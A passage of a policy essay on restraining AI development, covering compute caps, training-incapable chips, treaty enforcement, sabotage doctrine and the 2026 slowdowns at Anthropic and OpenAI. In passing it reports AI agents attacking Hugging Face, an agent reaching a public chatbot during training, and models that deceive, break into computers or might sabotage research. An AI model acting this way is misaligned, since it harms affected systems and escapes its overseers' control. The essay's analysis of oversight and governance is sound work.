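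- **Vaccine challenge trials**, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine: 1 to 10 trillion dollars and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The list has another eleven plausible cases that the group had not investigated, including human genetic engineering, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. In three further cases, such as the periods when AI funding fell sharply, people passed up a valuable technology for other reasons.

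These numbers don't measure how often restraint works. The group searched for technologies that people did not pursue, so it left out failed attempts at restraint. A longer list by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas has the same problem. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) points out that people abandoned or delayed many promising technologies that others had thought inevitable, and Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis. 160 successes would be a remarkable record if people had tried to restrain 200 technologies, but a poor one if they had tried to restrain 5,000. Some candidates may not involve restraint at all. Early electric cars, for example, could have lost to petrol cars because of fashion or bad batteries.

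The estimates of value are also rough. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (April 2023), Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from the three investigated cases and put the annual cost of blocking nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars in some cases, well above the range in the list. He also identified a more serious weakness, that it isn't clear who could have collected the money. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier may be worth a trillion dollars to the world, but its maker would earn only a small part of that, so giving it up wouldn't take much restraint.

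His account of how restraint works is more useful than the totals. Regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but hardly any if they reject something that would have gone well, so they tend to refuse. Blocking use also slows development, since builders who complete few reactors don't learn to make them cheaper. A small group of scientists can also keep a subject off limits for years, though such a taboo can collapse quickly. Climate scientists avoided geoengineering research until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

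### How far the precedents apply to AI

Societies have held back in several fields for decades, so it is false that people always build what they can. Restraint has lasted mainly where the technology's advantage was doubtful (biological weapons), where others could see the work (nuclear weapons), or where most people found the product repellent (human clones). These cases don't refute Bostrom's completion conjecture, because it sets no deadline for developing a technology.

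The successful bans were also narrow. Governments gave up germ weapons and banned cloning children, but they still allowed microbiology and the cloning of sheep. This supports Kurzweil's case for narrow bans over Joy's for broader ones, at least on what is achievable. A similar ban on superintelligence would still allow ordinary AI, but inspectors would need a way to tell the two apart. Joy wrote that verification gets harder as the forbidden activity gets harder to distinguish from a legitimate one. A half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may look much the same as one updating a search engine.

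Unlike most of these technologies, AI already makes money for the people who would have to stop developing it. No company earned money from anthrax bombs or cloned children. Korzekwa expected AI companies to capture more of the value they create than reactor builders could, and the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest he was right. Among the cases above, recombinant DNA had the most obvious commercial future, and researchers paused work on it for only seven months.

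AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. A spy who steals a bomb design still has to find uranium, while a thief who copies a trained model's file needs only suitable hardware to run it. This makes a ban more fragile, because a single leak could undo years of restraint. But easy copying also gives whoever is ahead some reason not to build the technology at all, as it did with biological weapons, since rivals may soon have it too.

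The most encouraging similarity is with nuclear weapons. A state needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and a company needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories make, to train a frontier model. Korzekwa thought that the lessons of nuclear power would apply better if powerful AI turned out to need large facilities and equipment that is easy to track, and so far it does. But the similarity may weaken. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of performance, while nobody has found a way to reduce the uranium needed for a bomb by nearly as much.

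## Could governments prevent superintelligence from being built?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed before the end of the year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Signers did not have to agree on how to measure consensus or who would enforce the ban.

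The institute published a poll of American adults alongside the statement. A combined 64 percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Only 5 percent wanted fast, unregulated development. A campaigning organisation ran the poll. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but someone can think that and still oppose a ban.

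On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would outlaw the construction of more AI computing capacity in the United States. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* describes that bill and argues against it.

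A ban on superintelligence itself is hard to enforce because a court could tell that a system qualified only after it had been built. A workable law has to forbid an earlier step that inspectors can measure.

A ban in one country would also gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan works through an example with the same six-month lead, in which the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, so its progress slows as it gets closer and has less to copy.

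### A cap on training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They drafted an international agreement that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council. To persuade other countries to join, they would offer security and access to AI for permitted uses, and they would sanction countries that still refused.

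The agreement caps training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, at 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, exceeded the cap, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship, probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip did about 10^15 useful operations a second, the total was roughly 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap. Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a successor to the best of them.

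To enforce the cap, governments need to know where the chips are. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the monitored chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices inside the chips might replace some of the inspections.

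The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. Specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so agencies could monitor them through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, a sign that someone had broken the rules.

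Governments would lift the restrictions once researchers had a long record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They might also require progress on unemployment and concentrated power. Researchers may be unable to build that record in alignment without training the more capable models on which new problems appear.

### Why a fixed cap erodes

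Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that trend continued, after five years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. A training run within the legal cap would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months of this progress, and Astra after a little over six years.

The speed of this erosion is uncertain, because the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

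| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP achieves after five years, in today's FLOP | Years until an unmonitored 10^22 run matches a 10^24 run today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.6 × 10^24 | 11.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 10^29 | 2 |

Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up. At the threefold rate, it would have to fall to 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, which is below the level at which monitoring now begins. The limit on unregistered hardware would shrink just as fast, from 16 H100s to a single H100 in two and a half years. A year or two later, it would begin to cover powerful gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

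Unless governments lowered the limit on hardware, small groups could do more each year as algorithms improved. Sixteen H100s running for a year at half their rated speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a quarter of the cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after five years the same number of operations would achieve as much as about fifteen times the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1.

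The agreement also restricts research because a sudden advance could leave the cap too high, even if governments had been lowering it to match the average trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. A method other than deep learning might need far less computing than that.

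Restricting AI research would also hinder useful science, because it is hard to separate the research that should be restricted from the rest. A method that makes training cheaper helps someone building a better hearing aid as much as someone building a superintelligence, and an inspector who reads the paper can't tell which use its author has in mind. Policing researchers has also become harder since Scher and colleagues wrote, because AI systems now do part of AI research and investigators can't rely on them to report violations. Investigators would have to read records of what people ask the systems to do.

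Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before anyone trains an AI that can largely automate AI research or cause a catastrophe just by running, because after that, limits on training are not enough. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the same point. Governments would then also have to control how people use existing models, including stolen copies.

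### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would control the kind of chip used rather than the size of the training run. Three of them, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarise it in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint.

A trained model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, while running the model (inference) uses them without changing them. A chip designer can therefore restrict the operations that training needs and keep the ones that inference needs. The strictest version builds an approved model's weights into the circuit, where nobody can change them. Such chips already exist but sell poorly because better models soon make them obsolete, a drawback that a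 pause in AI development would remove.

The United States and China would first have to agree, each on condition that it could verify the other's compliance. Governments would then stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models, which they could do at several points in the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors. Meanwhile, inspectors would register existing chips and check that nobody was training models on them. Owners would replace these chips with inference-only ones as those became available. Researchers could still train models for declared, open projects at a few internationally governed sites.

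This plan would need much less trust than a cap once the old chips were gone, because owners of the new chips couldn't use them for training. Holliday points out that AI systems couldn't train their successors on them either. Until the old chips were gone, though, inspectors would have to find and watch them, much as they would under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement. People could also keep getting more out of approved models by giving them better tools or more time, or by running many copies at once.

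Fithian, Holliday and their co-author think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training gets more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, it would improve about 59,000-fold in ten years, and a training run that took 100,000 chips at the start would then take two. Even if it improved only 1.5-fold a year, the same run would take about 1,700 chips. A ten-year pause is therefore realistic only if progress in algorithms also slows down.

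A ban on new training chips might work. Researchers could then run few large experiments, but the evidence discussed earlier doesn't settle whether better researchers can make up for that shortage. The more they can, the easier an intelligence explosion is to start and the sooner a ban would stop working, so bans would be least effective when they are most needed.

### Could anyone cheat?

*Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Fithian thinks cheating would be very hard, because a cheater would have to keep an enormous number of chips busy for months while pretending to use them for something else. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. The two claims are about different things, since it is easy to see a very large data centre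 but hard to see what it is being used for. Its purpose matters less if governments know about every large centre and have inspectors in each one.

*How to Catch a GPU*, summarised in *Is a pause enforceable?*, estimates that a pause is enforceable as long as dangerous training needs more than about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, though active concealment might raise that figure. It also warns that inspectors could not fully rule out hidden sites even at 100,000. If an Astra-sized run takes 100,000 H100s now, which is probably an underestimate, threefold progress each year would bring it down to 10,000 in about two years.

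Smugglers have already moved chips on that scale. *5G CATS* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At the 2025 price above, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s, though the smuggled chips probably went to many buyers. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of a California server company, whom prosecutors accuse of routing more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. American export controls govern who may buy a chip, but not where it goes afterwards. Investigators pieced these cases together from shipping and payment records months or years later, and enforcing a treaty would require finding missing chips much faster.

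Better tools exist, but most are untested on this scale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what, and think governments could introduce them in about a year. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving new licences. Each part of the chip generates a random number, and only the holder of a secret key can produce a licence that matches it, so nobody can reuse an old one. The paper's calculations assume that each chip has about a thousand of these parts and that each part needs two licences a day. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the AI companies, with access to messages, code and computing records. The inspectors could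 discover a forbidden experiment too small to show up in a count of chips, but they wouldn't find an undeclared site.

### How long could an agreement hold?

Detecting a cheater is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. Gan models two countries that have both paused, with one six months behind, while each keeps installing more computers for ordinary uses. The more computers the follower has, the faster it could secretly match the leader's best model. At the start of the pause, this would take 12 months. Two years later, it would take less than six, even though neither country's best model had improved.

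As the time to respond shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, that happens when the response time falls below 6.9 months, nearly 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost means the countries never have reason to agree. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses.

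The model gives reason for caution about plans such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause is almost twice as long as the agreement lasts in the model, even with cheap monitoring. A hardwired pause would avoid much of this problem, because the computers that countries kept installing couldn't train models. Better algorithms would still shorten the response time, though more slowly.

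Large stocks of idle training chips also make it risky to end a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could use them all at once and improve AI extremely fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines this concern in a model of a single company. In that model, catching up quickly can reduce risk because the company spends less time with each dangerous generation of models. A one-year pause at the start makes the company's whole path safer, but one that begins after about 13 months makes it more dangerous. The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that danger rises only in proportion to speed. If moving quickly through several generations of models increases danger by more than that, idle chips are a reason to prefer the plan that retires them.

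### Sabotage in place of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of prevention that needs no agreement between governments. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival get close to a superintelligence that could dominate it. If every power expects this, none has much to gain from trying to build one. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

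A state could first use spies or hackers to quietly sabotage a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest agreeing on these steps beforehand and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to start a wider war.

Their critics doubt that a state would know when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a company might be one training run from superintelligence or ten years away, and even its own staff might not know. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A state that relied on signs such as chip counts could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or attack over a false alarm. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford also questions whether a strike would do lasting damage, since the target could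 have copies of its model elsewhere. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 shows the danger, because Iraq afterwards put far more effort into the secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed.

Sabotage may still have a place in a treaty, because every treaty needs a way to respond to a country that openly ignores it. Aaron Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* includes sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure among the possible responses to violations. Inspections would make the threat of sabotage more credible and hasty attacks less likely, since governments would know more about what they were attacking. But the threat is weaker against states with nuclear weapons, and the states most able to build superintelligence have them.

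### Who would hold the controls?

Global control of computer chips worries many people who are not worried about superintelligence. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested that if small computers became dangerous, the world would alter laptop and phone chips so that they couldn't train AI. A reader replied that this was the frightening part, because people would lose control over their own machines. Off-switches raise the same concern on a larger scale, because whoever held the licence key could shut down a country's AI chips within hours. Requiring signatures from several governments would stop any one of them from authorising forbidden training, but it would also let each of them refuse a licence to everyone else.

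Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. They also suggest reducing the risk of abuse through narrow legal powers and control by several countries. Their answer is persuasive if superintelligence is near and might obey its owners. For someone who thinks it is a century away, the agreement would bring surveillance a hundred years before there was anything to prevent.

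A pause would also make existing AI companies more powerful. If nobody can train a better model, the owners of the approved ones have no new competitors. The proposal in Mint calls for regulation to stop them from exploiting that advantage, but others suspect the companies want it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June report on slowing AI came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. This is a Chinese university centre's view, not the government's, but Chinese negotiators would probably also ask why Anthropic is calling for a pause.

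### What governments have said and done

During a week at the United Nations in September 2026, governments repeatedly discussed control of AI but did not propose a ban. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the week. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted every country to license AI systems, halt work on recursive self-improvement and bar companies that broke basic safety rules from its market.

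Trump had dismissed the dangers earlier in the month, saying that the United States must stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Yet his administration has been willing to stop individual models. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most capable models, which stayed offline for several weeks, Fortune (2026) reports. In July Trump raised the possibility of further controls after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*. So the American government can halt a frontier model quickly, but it objects to being bound by other countries.

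The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* takes the June suspension as evidence that pauses fail. Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, and it said the weakness that had worried officials could already be reproduced in rival systems. This is a good argument against stopping only one company, but it has little bearing on an agreement that stops all of them, which both designs require.

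The United States and China have opened a dialogue on AI, but neither has accepted a limit on training. Smaller countries also have some leverage, since the Netherlands and Germany are home to ASML and Zeiss. Fithian thinks that cutting off supplies to a superpower that openly refused to pause could at least slow it down a lot, but that forcing it to stop would be much harder than persuading it. China has tried to make every part of the chip supply chain itself but still depends on foreign components. The longer other countries restrict its supplies, the more reason it has to replace those components with its own. If it succeeded, those countries would lose their best means of enforcing a pause.

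Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of a hardwired pause, though he expects it could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. Scher and colleagues worry about waiting, because chips spread and algorithms improve in the meantime. If governments wait two years for a disaster to persuade them, then at threefold yearly progress a cheater will need to hide only one-ninth as much hardware as now.

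## Could progress be slowed or capped instead of stopped?

A treaty banning superintelligence has no effect until several governments agree to it, but a company can slow down on its own. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their work for a few weeks at a time. By the end of November, each was calling for rules that would also bind its competitors. Anthropic wanted to limit how fast AI can improve itself, and OpenAI wanted to limit how far AI can get ahead of people.

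### The slowdowns of 2026

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop developing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It later offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed this offer as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

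In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the pace of AI development, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They asked for preparations that would let the industry slow down if it had to. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi describes a long argument in August about when slowing down would be wise. OpenAI paused parts of its training that month. In September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent reached a public chatbot on the internet during a training task.

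In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a group of agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

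He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. The models of 2026 can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

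### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Common Dreams describes pacing as safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before advancing its models further.

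Anthropic also took two steps on its own. First, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety work was still behind in January. Second, the company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. That count is Anthropic's own and doesn't measure how serious the weaknesses were.

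The second step is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor steady.

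There is some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. METR, which began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices after an agreement in October, found in November that the models were improving about twice as fast. News accounts differ on the cause: The Straits Times attributes the faster pace to help from AI, while Business Standard describes a doubling since the previous year, with AI assistance as one factor. The early part of an intelligence explosion might look like this, though a doubling alone does not amount to one.

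### What a wait does to the pace

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each generation of models and has to use the newest generation to build the next. A 60-day wait after each generation would lengthen the cycle to 180 days, so the company would build a third fewer generations in a year.

| Wait after each generation | Generations per year | Reduction | Most generations per year if building took no time |
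|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – | No limit |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 10% | 26 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 33% | 6.1 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 43% | 4.1 |

Only the right-hand column bears on a singularity. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, the first ten doublings take just under two years. Adding a 60-day wait after each one stretches that to about 3.6 years. After that, doublings come roughly every 60 days and never faster. Growth is still exponential and extremely fast, but it no longer becomes infinite at a fixed date.

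A waiting period between generations caps progress only if there is a limit to how much each generation can improve on the last. If each is at most twice as capable as its predecessor, a 90-day wait limits improvement to about 17-fold a year, and a 60-day wait to about 68-fold. A 14-day wait would barely limit progress, since it would allow a 70-million-fold improvement a year.

A company could also respond to a wait between generations by making bigger jumps. If each generation takes 120 days and doubles capability, a year with no waits gives about an eightfold gain. With a 60-day wait between generations, the company gets the same yearly gain if each generation is 2.8 times as capable as the last. It would have good reason to try this, and bigger jumps are harder for evaluators to prepare for.

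Amodei's proposed rule would cover frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody has to decide what counts as significant. A company might make ten small upgrades, none of them significant on its own. It might also train a small model that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at everything else, which would do more for recursive self-improvement than one would expect from its overall scores.

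Rivals who don't wait would catch up. In the example above, if a competitor six months behind builds at the same speed but ignores a 60-day rule, the two would be even in about 18 months. Six months is close to the lead Amodei describes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

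### Research does not stop during the wait

The table also overstates how much the waiting period slows progress, because it leaves out any progress made while the new model sits idle. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed up. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both delays are only two or three times as long as a single wait, however many generations of models the company builds along the way. If the proportion held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of nearly six months. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would therefore not provide the extra year or two he hoped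 for in September.

The AI Futures Project reached similar results, as expected, since both estimates use its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

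He estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining sets progress back by only two or three days, although he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, so the training run starts later but uses those improvements. The delay that made the headlines is therefore probably the less important of Anthropic's two steps.

These models measure only how much later dangerous abilities would arrive, but a waiting period also gives people time to examine a new AI model before it works on its successor. If the new model had learned to sabotage research, for example, two weeks might be enough to notice before it had worked on anything important. This would help even if the wait didn't slow progress, but it requires tests that can find the problem before the wait ends, and no agreed test exists.

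Lifland supports the waiting period and wants a longer one. He would rather cap the computing that companies may use for AI research, which would limit the experiments they can run and the number of AI researchers they can put to work. Unlike Amodei, he thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The United States isn't far enough ahead of China to slow down for that long without an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research at once to show that America was serious. He would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

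### A limit measured against people

A waiting period slows progress without limiting how far it goes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This comes close to a promise to prevent the Singularity, because people who can still follow a machine's actions have not lost the ability to predict or steer events.

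The limit would rise as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of thresholds. To cross the first, they would have to show that people could still monitor what a model was doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as its models have improved.

OpenAI proposed an earlier version of this idea in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), suggesting that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate each year. It also said that an international authority, like the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would probably have to inspect the most advanced projects. The 2026 proposal has a more ambitious goal but doesn't call for inspections. As Constantin points out, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check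 compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman conceded that this was "a high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Suppose a model reads the start of a sentence and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

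OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a shared measure of progress on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity is useful for this because it is a single number that falls steadily as models get better, and a company can't improve it just by training a model for a particular test.

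It has serious drawbacks as a legal limit, though. The score depends on which text the company uses and how its software divides words into pieces, so two companies' scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Pachocki acknowledged both problems, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

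Perplexity also doesn't measure ability relative to people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting text than even fairly small language models, which could do very little else well. Regulators would need other evidence to work out which score corresponds to "too far beyond human understanding".

"Human capabilities" also needs a definition. A limit based on what an unaided person can do will hardly move for decades. If the limit is instead based on what people can do with the best available AI, each new model makes people more capable and so raises the limit for the next one, which means the limit would not restrain progress. The difference matters most to anyone who hopes that people will keep up by augmenting themselves, because the limit could then rise with the abilities of a few augmented people while everyone else fell further behind.

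### Whose rules, and who checks them?

Both companies say they need common rules because they lose business by being cautious. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. The complaint is reasonable, and a company in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier would make it. Others see the proposals as an attempt by the leading companies to protect their position.

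Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that Amodei has plenty of ideas for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who would regulate it. He expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to shut out everyone else, according to a hostile account of the essay republished by Freedom Bunker. In September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times made a similar charge on China's behalf, calling pacing an attempt to hold the country back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's support for tighter limits on selling chips to China makes that charge easy to believe in Beijing, whatever his motives.

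Not every rival slowed down, either. Google's Demis Hassabis endorsed the September essay, but Google released four frontier Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A new release doesn't prove that a company is cutting corners on safety, but Anthropic and OpenAI can't expect to keep voluntarily losing ground for long while a competitor of Google's size continues at full speed.

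Tech Trenches raises the most practical objection: nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the pretraining delay, because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts. The delay is probably real, as the blogger accepts. Anthropic had told prospective investors in a document on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month to protect its model from theft, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. But the delay was already at least a month old when Amodei announced it, eleven days after the company's shares began trading.

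Anthropic released its commercial products on time, including two updated models on 9 November. But it paused the general release of newer frontier models until it could detect misuse better, which may cost it more than the delay in pretraining. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. For example, a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could count as safety research and soon afterward become the basis of a more capable model.

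Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls them an excellent idea but reports that companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. Evaluators could verify both of Anthropic's measures fairly easily if they could see the training schedule and the records of what each model has been doing, but if they see only what the company chooses to show, they would mostly lend it credibility.

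Zvi also presses Amodei on why he rejects a pause. The danger that authoritarian states would get ahead is an objection to America stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to a pause that includes China. Zvi wants Amodei to say so if he would welcome that kind of pause. If he wouldn't, his case depends on AI's benefits and on his belief that companies can build it safely, and Zvi finds no argument for that belief in the essay. Representative Greg Casar, who has sponsored a ban with Bernie Sanders, thinks slowing down is not enough.

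### What delay costs

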